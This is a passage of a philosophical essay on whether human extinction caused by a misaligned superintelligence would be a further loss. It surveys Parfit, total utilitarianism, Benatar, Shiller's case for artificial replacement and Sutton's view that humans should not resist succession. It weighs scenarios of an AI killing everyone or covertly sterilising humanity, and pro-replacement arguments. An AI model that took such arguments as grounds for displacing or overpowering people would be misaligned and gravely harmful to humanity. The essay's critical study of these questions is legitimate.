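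A conscious survivor also poses a problem for the no-victim argument, which assumes a world where no one exists. A machine that had grown fond of people might miss them, as Verney does, and humanity's absence would then harm someone. Its grief might last for as long as the machine ran, whereas dogs that outlived their owners in a pandemic would miss them for only a few years.

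## Further-loss views: what would be lost and whether AI could replace it

Further-loss theorists also count what could have existed if humanity had survived, so they can explain why humanity's absence would be bad even if no machine grieves over it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Further-loss theorists disagree about why that matters, and whether a superintelligent AI could take the place of those others depends on their reasons.

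### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the second war kills only a further 1% of people. He expects most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

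His reason is the amount of history that may lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day long, everything since the first cities would fit into a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and the rest of this history would still happen.

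Parfit names two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and would regret the lost achievements in science, art and the struggle for a just world community. Their disagreement has no practical effect if a nuclear war kills everyone, since nobody is left to be happy or to do science. It matters if a superintelligence kills everyone, because the AI could go on to produce one of these goods without the other. An unconscious machine might complete physics, which would give the second group at least part of what it wanted but leave the utilitarians with nothing. A machine that enjoyed making paperclips would produce some of the happiness utilitarians value but none of the achievements the second group values.

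### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 British participants. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. The lesser catastrophe killed 80% instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and total death worst then said which difference was greater. Only 23% of this group gave Parfit's answer.

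Other participants saw one of four altered versions. One was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future. In a fourth, this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

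| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people usually focus on the victims and forget the future. The sterility result is the weakest support for this, because the increase in the American sample was not statistically significant. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) gave Parfit's answer, but this is a small group.

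Besides changing the quality of the future, the utopian version told participants that, if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some of them may have cared more about the knowledge than the happiness. That would matter a good deal for AI, because a superintelligence could kill everyone and still preserve human knowledge. None of the versions mentioned a successor, so we cannot tell from the results what people would think of one.

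The American and student samples were replications by the same team. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. Between 66% and 70% of participants in its American and Chinese surveys said yes, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier study. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering.

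That is some evidence that people care about more than Going Extinct, but not that they give the further loss nearly as much weight as Parfit did. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social issues, extinction risk came sixth, just behind law and order. In another survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's top priority, a much higher threshold than Parfit's view would suggest.

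### Future welfare

Parfit's utilitarians can appeal to the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more value in total. Every happy life that is never lived then counts as a loss. This is why the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, as Torres reports, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

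An AI successor could make up for this loss if it were conscious and its existence worth having, because the total view counts welfare equally no matter whose it is. Some longtermists can hardly object that machines are the wrong kind of beneficiary, because they already count digital people. Torres cites their estimate that at least 10<sup>58</sup> such people could live in computer simulations across the universe. If a person in a simulated world adds value, it is hard to see why an equally contented AI without a simulated world would not.

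Many philosophers reject the total view. Some think that adding happy people does not make the world better. Others object that the view implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Handfield's *A good exit* explains this as the claim that, for any fairly large population with excellent lives, a much larger one with lives of extremely low quality would be better. Nobody can create such a population of human beings, but a superintelligence might create one of digital minds by running copies of one barely contented program on every computer it could build.

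### A worked example

In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many future people extinction would prevent. He supposed that humanity might otherwise last ten million years, with lives of about 100 years and a constant population, which was then nearly five billion. That gives

5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion people.

With today's population of eight billion, Sagan's calculation would give 800 trillion lives. Bostrom's "conservative" figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which Schubert and colleagues quote, is twenty times Sagan's own. One can reach it by assuming that a billion people are alive at any one time over Parfit's billion years.

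Take one good human life as the unit of value and assume that all of Sagan's people would have had good lives. If an asteroid kills everyone, the further loss is 500 trillion units. If a superintelligence does, something may have to be subtracted. Let *p* be the chance that its successors are conscious, and *V* the total value of their lives if they are. The expected further loss, in trillions, is then

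500 − *p* × *V*.

| Value of the AI lives (*V*) | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 550 | 750 | 950 |
| 100 | 490 | 450 | 410 |
| 500 | 450 | 250 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −4,000 |

A negative result means a gain. If the AIs had a 10% chance of being conscious, their lives would have to be worth ten times as much as humanity's entire future to cancel the expected loss. If their lives would be miserable, a utilitarian would consider replacement worse than an empty planet, and a higher chance of consciousness would make it worse still.

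*V* could be negative even if the AI were not cruel. People keep billions of animals in bad conditions because it makes meat cheap, without wanting them to suffer. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might likewise use conscious programs as workers without considering how they felt. Factory farming is also a reason to think the figure of 500 trillion is too high, since a human future that included it would be worth less than its human lives alone.

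The table's figure of 5,000 trillion may be plausible, because machines need no sleep and can be copied. But if the planet can support ten times as much welfare in machines, people could build happy machines without going extinct. A fair comparison has to allow both futures the same technology, so the loss should be measured against that better human-led future, and 500 trillion is too low.

The deaths count for very little in this calculation. Eight billion lives are 1/62,500 of Sagan's total of 500 trillion, so if *V* is that total, raising *p* by 0.002 percentage points would outweigh the killing of everyone alive. Someone who accepts the total view only as a ranking of outcomes can still say that the killing would be wrong. But they would have to regard the killing of all of humanity as a minor part of what was bad about the outcome, and many people will see this as a reason to reject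 the total view.

The expected loss can also be misleading. If *p* is 50% and *V* is 500 trillion, the formula gives a loss of 250 trillion. But the actual loss would be either zero, if the machines are conscious and replace everything that the total view counts, or the full 500 trillion, if they aren't conscious. Someone who dislikes gambling with the entire future would consider that gamble worse than a certain loss of 250 trillion.

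### Moral agents

Torres describes two arguments that extinction would be bad because it would remove moral agents from the world. This differs from a loss of welfare, since a universe of blissful cows might do well on the total view without containing any moral agents. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for their actions, which makes them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". Toby Ord argues that, if we are alone in the universe, nobody else will ever choose something because it is right. His argument would be much weaker if we found even one other planet whose inhabitants made such choices.

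Jonas would probably have denied that a machine could be such a foothold. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that only organisms have purposes of their own, because they must constantly work to stay alive. The machines he had in mind were fairly simple devices that correct their own course. A superintelligence that defended its power stations and replaced its worn-out chips would also have to work to keep going. One could reply that it would do so for the sake of some other goal, and that nothing would be at stake for the machine itself.

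If a superintelligence can be a moral agent, this argument has an odd consequence. A superintelligence that is morally responsible for killing everyone is itself a moral agent, so the moral universe survives and extinction involves no further loss. Extinction involves that loss only if the superintelligence is no more responsible than an asteroid would be, because then no moral agents are left.

Someone might avoid this by saying that what matters is *acting* on moral reasons, which a being that murders eight billion people does not do. That is more plausible, but humans often fail to act on moral reasons too, and Jonas and Ord were talking about what people are capable of. The machine might also improve. If a superintelligence came to regret the killing and devoted itself to protecting the remaining animals, it would be acting on moral reasons, and for much longer than any person could.

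### Unfinished projects

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but he thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because parts of it "aren't yet complete". He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn this preference into a reason that others should accept.

His explanation is that each human generation builds on the culture it learned from earlier ones, whereas chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000, and quantum mechanics about a century. It would be strange if we had already done everything such a species can do. On this account, extinction would be bad insofar as it prevented further good cultural developments.

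Knutzen thinks that moral tasks cannot explain why humanity should continue. Hunger is a reason to feed whoever exists, not to make sure that people go on existing. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue. This ought to make a superintelligence a promising replacement, since discovery is presumably what it would do best.

Suppose a superintelligent AI works out a complete theory of physics a month after killing everyone. If only the theory's existence matters, the AI has finished humanity's work, and much sooner than people would have. If it matters that humans finish it, the AI is like someone who murders a novelist and writes the last chapter. The chapter may be brilliant, but the novelist did not get to write it. Knutzen describes generations as taking part in a shared drama, which seems closer to the second view. Yet a young physicist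 can complete a dead colleague's work, and an AI that learned physics from human papers would stand in a similar relation to the people who wrote them. The theory would still be complete, even though the killing is a good reason to resent the AI.

If the AI were unconscious, it would also be doubtful whether anybody understood the theory. Some projects need human beings whatever the AI is like. Parfit's example of a wholly just world community is one, at least if the point was justice among people. An AI could set up a perfectly just society of machines, but that would not complete the human project.

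Handfield considers a related view, that what matters is the highest level of achievement humanity reaches. Extinction would then be no loss once people had reached their peak and could only repeat themselves. It might even be welcome if decline was coming. Handfield cites Thomas Hurka's remark that Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights. If an AI's work counts among humanity's achievements, a superintelligence could raise that peak far above what people would have reached alone.

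### What people value

Samuel Scheffler's view favours continuity, whereas Knutzen's favours change. Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He expects this prospect to make them despondent, and concludes in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We carry on writing books and planting trees even though we know that we will die, but it would be harder to see the point if we knew that everyone would soon be gone.

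Whether an AI successor would restore an activity's point depends on the activity. A cancer researcher works for patients, and there would be none. Someone who records birdsong for an archive might be glad to learn that a curious machine would listen to it. A priest might be delighted by a congregation of conscious machines, or might not consider it a congregation. As Knutzen reads Scheffler, people are attached to a historically defined form of life and want it preserved, so a successor would have to continue that form of life, not just be happy or clever.

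Another reason to doubt that AI could replace humanity comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. According to Handfield, Cohen thought that we have some reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something more valuable. For example, a widower who keeps his wife's old piano does not want a better one in its place. If people may value humanity in this way, then no successor can make up for its loss, however valuable the successor is. But Cohen admitted that other considerations can outweigh this reason.

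### Handfield's partial reasons

Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning that they depend on our own attachments and projects. He divides a generation's wellbeing into two parts:

wellbeing = private goods + shared goods.

A generation produces and enjoys private goods, such as good meals, by itself, but shared goods depend on later generations. If people begin a cathedral, their lives go better if their grandchildren finish it than if the grandchildren use the stones for a car park. The last generation has no successors to continue what it began, so extinction makes its members worse off.

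If Handfield is right, this counts against the no-victim argument, because humanity's absence harms the people who died by turning their projects into failures. That harm is additional to the years of life they lost, and it would occur even if the superintelligence killed them painlessly. An equivalence theorist can reply that a dead builder is no worse off for what later happens to a cathedral, though people who have promised a dying friend to look after her garden tend to feel that neglecting it would be bad for her.

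Since extinction will come eventually, postponing it only passes this misfortune on to a later generation, which is why Handfield calls the reasons partial. Impartial reasons, he argues, will eventually favour extinction. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years. If all later lives were going to be wretched, it would be better if nobody lived them, though the people alive at the time might badly want heirs. Machines could presumably tolerate conditions that people could not, so impartial reasons might not favour their extinction until later.

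Handfield allows the heirs to be non-human, but he requires some cultural continuity between them and us. In a footnote, he says that a remote and unrelated alien species that happened to achieve what we hoped for would do nothing for our wellbeing. He suggests that a more refined model could measure how closely two generations are related and weight the shared goods accordingly. On such a model, an AI that finished our cathedrals because it had learned to care about them from our books would have a high weight, while one that pulled them down for the stone would have none, or would make things worse.

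He also mentions a case in which impartial reasons favour the next generation's existence but partial reasons count against it. That generation would be happy but would destroy the institutions we love, so we would rather it never existed. He finds this unlikely because values seldom change so sharply from parents to children. A misaligned superintelligence would bring such a change. If it filled the Earth with contented machines and melted down every bell and statue, an impartial observer might see the machines' contentment as compensation, but the people whose work it destroyed would have no reason to.

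### Humanity as valuable in itself

Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value: it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and natural wonders are. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) reports Frick's view that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to make sure humanity survives, unless future lives would be very bad. If he is right, replacing humanity with an AI would mean losing something valuable even if the AI had value of its own, just as replacing a rainforest with a botanical garden would mean losing the forest even if the garden were pleasant to visit and had more species.

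This holds only if the AI would not itself be a continuation of humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick's paper leaves open, at its end, what the survival of humanity involves, and that people often speak of humanity as if it were a corporate body, independent of its members. A university can replace every student and professor over sixty years and still be the same university. Whether it could survive a machine killing them all and lecturing to other machines in the same buildings is much less clear.

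Fanciullo objects to every view on which humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He includes Frick's view, part of Scheffler's, and Kaczmarek and Beard's argument that we would wrong past people if we let the sacrifices they made for later generations come to nothing. He expects these theorists to say that a future in which every life is barely worth living is better than extinction, and that one in which every life is barely not worth living is worse than extinction. He then moves from one future to the other by changing one life at a time.

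Suppose a million people will live, half with barely good lives and half with barely bad ones. Their welfare adds up to zero, so if humanity has any additional value, this future is better than extinction. Now suppose one of the good lives is barely bad instead. If the future is no longer better than extinction, humanity's value was too small to outweigh the difference between a barely good life and a barely bad one. If it is still better, we can keep changing lives until the future stops being better than extinction, and Fanciullo sees no principled reason for that to happen at one point rather than another.

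A defender could say that around the middle the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal. Einstein and Bach may have been equal in genius in this way, since one more paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Fanciullo replies that there must still be a first future that is definitely worse than extinction, and that its position would be just as arbitrary. He concludes that only the welfare of future lives matters.

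The objection would also apply to anyone who values both liberty and safety, since they cannot say exactly how much safety a given liberty is worth. Yet few people conclude that only safety matters. Even if nobody can locate the point, it need not be arbitrary, because it may depend on how valuable humanity is, which we know only roughly.

Replacement by AI is a cleaner test of whether extinction would destroy anything of value besides welfare, because it does not require weighing humanity's value against bad lives. In one imagined case, people freely decide to have no more children, live happily to the end and leave the Earth to conscious machines with exactly as much welfare as later humans would have had. If only welfare matters, nothing is lost. Those who think something is lost have a reason to believe that welfare is not all that matters, though their judgment may not be impartial.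 Handfield would say that the loss is real but mostly a loss to us.

### Whether a misaligned AI's future could be valuable

All of these views depend on what the future would be like after a misaligned AI had taken over. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that such a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the AI had inherited human values reliably and in detail. He thinks that leaving out just one of the many components of human values could ruin the result. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that shared all our other values but did not care about variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

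The case that divides people most is hedonium, a name philosophers sometimes use for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In this case, a superintelligence takes the planet apart and rebuilds it as hedonium, and nothing on it remembers, hopes or talks to anyone. Someone who accepts the total view and thinks that pleasure is the only good has to regard this as close to the best thing that could happen to the Earth. The people Parfit describes who value art and science would see a wasteland despite the pleasure. Yudkowsky's argument counts against hedonium only for people who already think that a good life needs more than pleasure.

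Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, was more hopeful in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asked which AIs we should be happy to see flourish on their own terms, even though their goals differ from ours. He separated this from the question of which AIs deserve our sympathy. That seems right, because a being such as a toddler may be able to suffer, and so deserve kindness, without being fit to run a planet.

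Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's flourishing might recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by building it, but thought that further reflection could move this figure to zero or to more than 90%. In the worked example, a quarter would make *p* × *V* equal to 125 trillion and leave a further loss of 375 trillion. The range he gave is more informative than his guess because it covers nearly every position from Yudkowsky's view to the view that the loss would be small.

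Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training gives an AI strange preferences only loosely related to what its trainers wanted, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that artificial sweeteners now satisfy. There is little reason for such preferences to favour a world full of happy or interesting minds. A possible reply is that today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their preferences may be less alien than those of the systems Yudkowsky had in mind in 2009. But an AI could learn what people value without coming to value it too.

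An AI's killing of humanity would also be evidence about its values. Even if most possible superintelligences had decent values, the ones that exterminate people would be among the worst. Estimates of *V* for the extinction scenario should therefore consider AIs that would kill eight billion people, not AIs in general. This lowers the chance of a just or affectionate machine society more than the chance of a happy one, because ruthless beings can still be happy. There could be exceptions, since a machine might kill out of fear and build something admirable once it felt safe.

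If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, however, a human future is also at risk. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a peaceful and prosperous civilization could miss most of the value within its reach through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. We would then lose less in an AI takeover than it seems, because people might well have missed most of that value anyway. This lowers the figure of 500 trillion from which we subtract the value of the AI's future, but it doesn't raise the value of the AI's future itself.

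### The same extinction without an asteroid

If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, each of the losses in this table would be complete. The other columns show whether three kinds of AI successor could make up for them.

| Loss | Asteroid | Unconscious AI that completes science | Matter turned into pleasure | Conscious AI society that carries on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future welfare | No | No | Yes | Yes, if their lives are good |
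| Moral agents | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Unfinished projects | No | Some, if it need not be us who finish them | No | Most, on the same condition |
| What people value | No | A little | No | Much of it, but not the people |
| Humanity's final value | No | No | No | Only if the society counts as humanity |

Further-loss theorists can fund an asteroid defence together without discussing their reasons. They could also agree to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, as long as they thought its future would be bad or empty. They would disagree about what to do if prevention might fail. A total utilitarian would have reason to spend money on making any AI that might outlive us capable of happiness. Knutzen's argument gives a reason to make it curious, and Scheffler's gives a reason to teach it to look after what we leave behind. Someone who shares Frick's view and also thinks that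 only human beings can be humanity would think the money for all three should go to keeping people alive.

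## Pro-extinctionist views and the replacement of humans by AI

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to die out than to continue. Most would welcome an extinction that harmed nobody, but they could still contribute to an asteroid defence, because an asteroid would kill people who want to live.

Pro-extinctionists disagree about what should follow human extinction. Some want final extinction, usually to end suffering or to protect the rest of nature, and would not want anything like us to take our place. Others hold the replacement view, and want better beings, such as AIs, to replace *Homo sapiens*. The title of a paper that Torres lists as forthcoming in *The Journal of Value Inquiry* calls these positions "Traditional and Silicon Valley Pro-Extinctionism".

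### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues for this by comparing pain and pleasure when a person exists with pain and pleasure when that person never exists. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses Benatar's argument to talk people out of having children.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
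| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing is better than existing with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. Torres applies the comparison to the whole species and infers that, for Benatar, Being Extinct would be both positively good and better than continuing to exist.

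The asymmetry would explain why a couple should avoid having a child who would live in agony, but need not have a child who would be happy. Narveson reached the same judgement from the idea that people break a duty only if somebody suffers, so we can accept the judgement without the asymmetry. The asymmetry also implies that it would be better never to have been born than to live eighty happy years with one toothache. Benatar accepts this, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt him.

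Benatar's conclusion applies only to starting lives, because people who already exist normally have an interest in continuing to live. He therefore rejects "killing-extinction" and accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and eventually die of other causes. Torres describes the difference as roughly that between involuntary and voluntary extinction, but dying-extinction can also be involuntary. For example, a superintelligence could secretly release a virus that made everyone infertile without killing anyone. Anyone who condemns this must object to the coercion rather than to killing.

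### Pessimists and environmentalists

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that people swing between need and boredom, and that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. He never openly called for human extinction, but two later German pessimists did. Philipp Mainländer recommended celibacy, and thought some people might also choose suicide. Eduard von Hartmann wanted to end all life in the universe. Since nobody knew how, he urged people to go on developing science and civilization until they found a way. This gave him a reason to oppose human extinction in the near future, because nobody would be left to end the rest of life. That reason would not apply if a superintelligence that shared his aim survived us.

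These philosophers thought that life is bad by its nature, whereas empirical pessimists think it is bad because of how things have turned out. Torres cites, among other evidence, about 440,000 murders a year, 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related illnesses, 280 million people with depression, and 10 million deaths a year from cancer. (Torres writes that three people die of cancer every second, but the annual figure works out to about one every three seconds.) A reviewer objected that the world may still be making progress if more and more people are well off. Torres, who leans towards empirical pessimism but not pro-extinctionism, answers that suffering counts for more than happiness. Even so, people could reduce most of these figures. The figures support extinction only if trying to reduce them is hopeless, or if no amount of happiness could outweigh the suffering that remained.

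Environmental arguments for human extinction don't depend on whether human lives are worth living, because other species might be better off without us even if every human were happy. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere.

Most people in this tradition reject killing, but efilists (from "life" spelled backwards), like the Gaia Liberation Front, are an exception. Truthdig describes them as wanting to end all sentient life, and willing to do so by force if they could. In May 2025 one of them bombed a fertility clinic in California, killing himself and injuring four people. Torres estimates that the movement has a few hundred members.

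The philosopher Hermann Vetter is a more respectable exception. Knutsson (2022) quotes a 1968 conference discussion in which Vetter said that the real evil of a nuclear war that ended humanity would be the suffering. If everyone instead vanished painlessly in a millionth of a second, he would regard it as "the attainment of Nirvana". Vetter would apparently have seen nothing to regret if a superintelligence killed everyone in this way, though Benatar would condemn the superintelligence.

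### Extinction as the lesser evil

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who gives special weight to suffering, starts from a weaker claim, that extinction would be "less bad" than continued existence. He does not long for extinction or call it good. He asks what someone with this view may do about it, and sets aside killing, forced sterilisation and collective suicide to focus on ordinary acts. Such a person might argue that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence, or might support a medical technology that carries a small risk of extinction.

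Knutsson argues that people who think extinction would be less bad may publish books, advise ministers and weigh risks in this way if other people may, since he finds nothing about their view that makes a difference. The most obvious possible difference is their motive. An official who votes to cut the asteroid budget because she hopes for an impact seems to act worse than one who does so because she wants the money for a women's refuge. Knutsson replies that his pro-extinctionist can have the second official's motive, since extinction need not be anyone's aim, and this reply works for most of his examples.

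His paper covers only extinction without replacement. Torres reports that elsewhere he calls an empty world "the best possible world" but denies that it would be good. A superintelligence that killed everyone and ran the planet would not leave an empty world, so his view does not imply that this outcome would be less bad than human survival.

### Why an AI successor may be no gain

For someone who wants to end suffering, the case for replacing humans with AI depends largely on whether the AI successor can suffer. Suppose a superintelligence runs a trillion conscious programs as workers, and each suffers a hundredth as much as the average person does now. Together they would suffer as much as ten billion people, more than all of humanity today. Replacing humans with these programs would therefore add suffering, though human extinction would also end factory farming.

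For traditional pro-extinctionists, replacement by unconscious machines would be almost as good as an empty planet. They therefore prefer unconscious machines to conscious ones, whereas most longtermists dread a future of unconscious machines and hope for conscious ones. Benatar's asymmetry, however, gives no reason to avoid creating machines that would feel only pleasure, because there would be no pain to avoid. It gives no reason to create them either.

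Environmentalists can set aside the question of consciousness and ask what the machines would do to forests and oceans. AI may well be worse for them than people are. Even selfish people have some reason to protect the biosphere, because a human economy needs breathable air, fresh water and insects to pollinate its crops. A machine economy might need none of these. In Torres's starting scenario, the superintelligence uses the planet's matter for its own purposes, and it has no reason to use only the matter in human bodies.

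According to Torres, most pro-extinctionists would say that a violent extinction greatly improves the situation once the last person has died, because human misery and human-caused destruction end. Here Torres overlooks that the superintelligence might cause more suffering and more destruction than we did. Torres does recognise the problem in Truthdig, writing that leaving the world to posthumans "won't do the trick" for people who think that creatures like us are bound to wreck it. For traditional pro-extinctionists, a superintelligence that persuaded everyone to stop having children and then switched itself off would come closest to the ideal.

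### Shiller's argument for replacement

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that we should give up our place to artificial creatures. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
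3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if different individuals would then come into existence.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support artificial lives that go much better, and the change would not cost us much.
5. We should therefore engineer our own extinction and leave these resources to artificial creatures.

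Shiller assumes the first two premises. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious, but points out that someone who relies on this doubt has no answer to the moral question if the doubt goes away. That is fair, but the doubt also affects when to act. Even if a small chance of consciousness gave replacement the higher expected value, replacement would be very hard to reverse, whereas waiting a century for better evidence would only delay the benefit.

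The second premise of Shiller's argument holds only if engineers can give a mind the character they want. The makers of a misaligned superintelligence have failed to do this, so the argument gives us no reason to welcome being replaced by one.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it with a parallel principle, which forbids us to improve our own lives when doing so harms future generations far more. Nearly everyone accepts this parallel principle because it condemns ruining the climate for our own gain. Shiller doesn't think we can accept it alone by saying that harming is worse than failing to help. In a non-identity case like Parfit's, our choice harms or helps nobody in particular. We choose between a happier and a less happy population, and Shiller sees no reason why only one of these choices should matter. He adds that almost every policy with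 distant effects does some harm, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything.

An intermediate position is that we owe later generations a decent life but not the best possible one. A ruined climate could leave many people without a decent life, while an ordinary human future need not. Someone who holds this position can give some weight to further benefits without agreeing that they outweigh people's attachment to having descendants of their own kind.

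The small sacrifice assumed in the fourth premise is also doubtful. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial progeny would keep them company. But for many people, giving up the chance to have children would be one of the greatest sacrifices of their lives.

Shiller does not want to bar anyone from having natural children. If even a modest minority kept having them, humanity would shrink but not disappear. In reply to another objection, he also allows that we might keep "a token number of human beings" for diversity. As long as either group survived, *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct in any sense. So his argument, if it succeeds, supports a far smaller human population, but not extinction.

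It also applies to the successors. If engineers later designed creatures with still better lives, those creatures would have to replace the first artificial generation, and so on. Shiller could reply that the first generation's lives would already be close to the best possible. Even then, a design that needed half the energy would allow twice as many such lives, so there would still be a reason to replace the first generation.

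One of the three objections Shiller considers is that a good life needs obstacles and weaknesses. He agrees, but answers that designers could include the right ones, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Another is that we could improve ourselves instead, which might lead to phyletic extinction if the changes went far enough. He expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for it, and adds that improved humans would still need farmland.

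The last of the three is that human beings add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that we could return the rest of the Earth to its natural state. The second reply is hard to reconcile with one of his footnotes, where he says it is about equally plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth so that artificial creatures can have the animals' resources too.

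Shiller invites anyone who can't accept his conclusion to reject one of his premises. A good candidate is the premise that a better life can replace a human one without loss, which he defends only indirectly. Handfield would say that, from our point of view, there is a loss, because our reasons to want heirs depend on our own projects and attachments. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. But people also favour their own children, and few philosophers call that a prejudice.

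Shiller's argument would not excuse a superintelligence that killed all eight billion of us and then created the creatures he describes, because he rejects force and assumes that replacement would do little harm to existing people. He would presumably still think the creatures' lives were better than ours.

One can also want artificial successors without wanting them to replace humans. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. His argument resembles Scheffler's, and unlike Shiller's, it would lose much of its force if no humans were around to benefit.

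### Moravec, Page, Sutton and Faggella

Several prominent people in technology have spoken about AI succeeding humanity, but not all of them recommend that humanity disappear. Hans Moravec comes closest to doing so. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec, by his own description, "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and then suggests ways to speed up the change. He calls the machines that will replace us "the children of our minds". He expects and favours replacement, though he doesn't call for violence in these passages.

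Google co-founder Larry Page's views on this subject are known through other people's reports. Truthdig attributes to him the statement that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the wording is the physicist Max Tegmark's. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark was summarising a position that Page defended in conversation, which included the claim that if digital minds are set free, the outcome will almost certainly be good. Page could believe this and also expect people to flourish alongside the machines, so the summary is weak evidence that he wants our species to end.

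Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards, both expects and favours the arrival of superintelligent AI. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which we should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS report on another talk, quotes him as saying that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good".

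It is less clear that Sutton favours the disappearance of human beings. Truthdig quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. According to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position. But he recommends "decentralized cooperation", which BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* explains as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes his hope that such cooperation can lead to both "AI and human flourishing". A violent takeover would contradict this ideal, since nobody benefits from being killed. Following his advice not to resist would still be disastrous if a superintelligence attacked.

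In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he expects succession. As the blog post *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience* summarises his argument, humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, someone will then build a superintelligence, and the most intelligent systems will gain influence over time. The successors could include humans augmented by AI. Even if each step is right, the argument shows only that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans, not that everyone else will die or that this would be good. The inevitability of an outcome also gives us no reason to hasten it, just as the certainty that our parents will die gives us no reason to make them die sooner.

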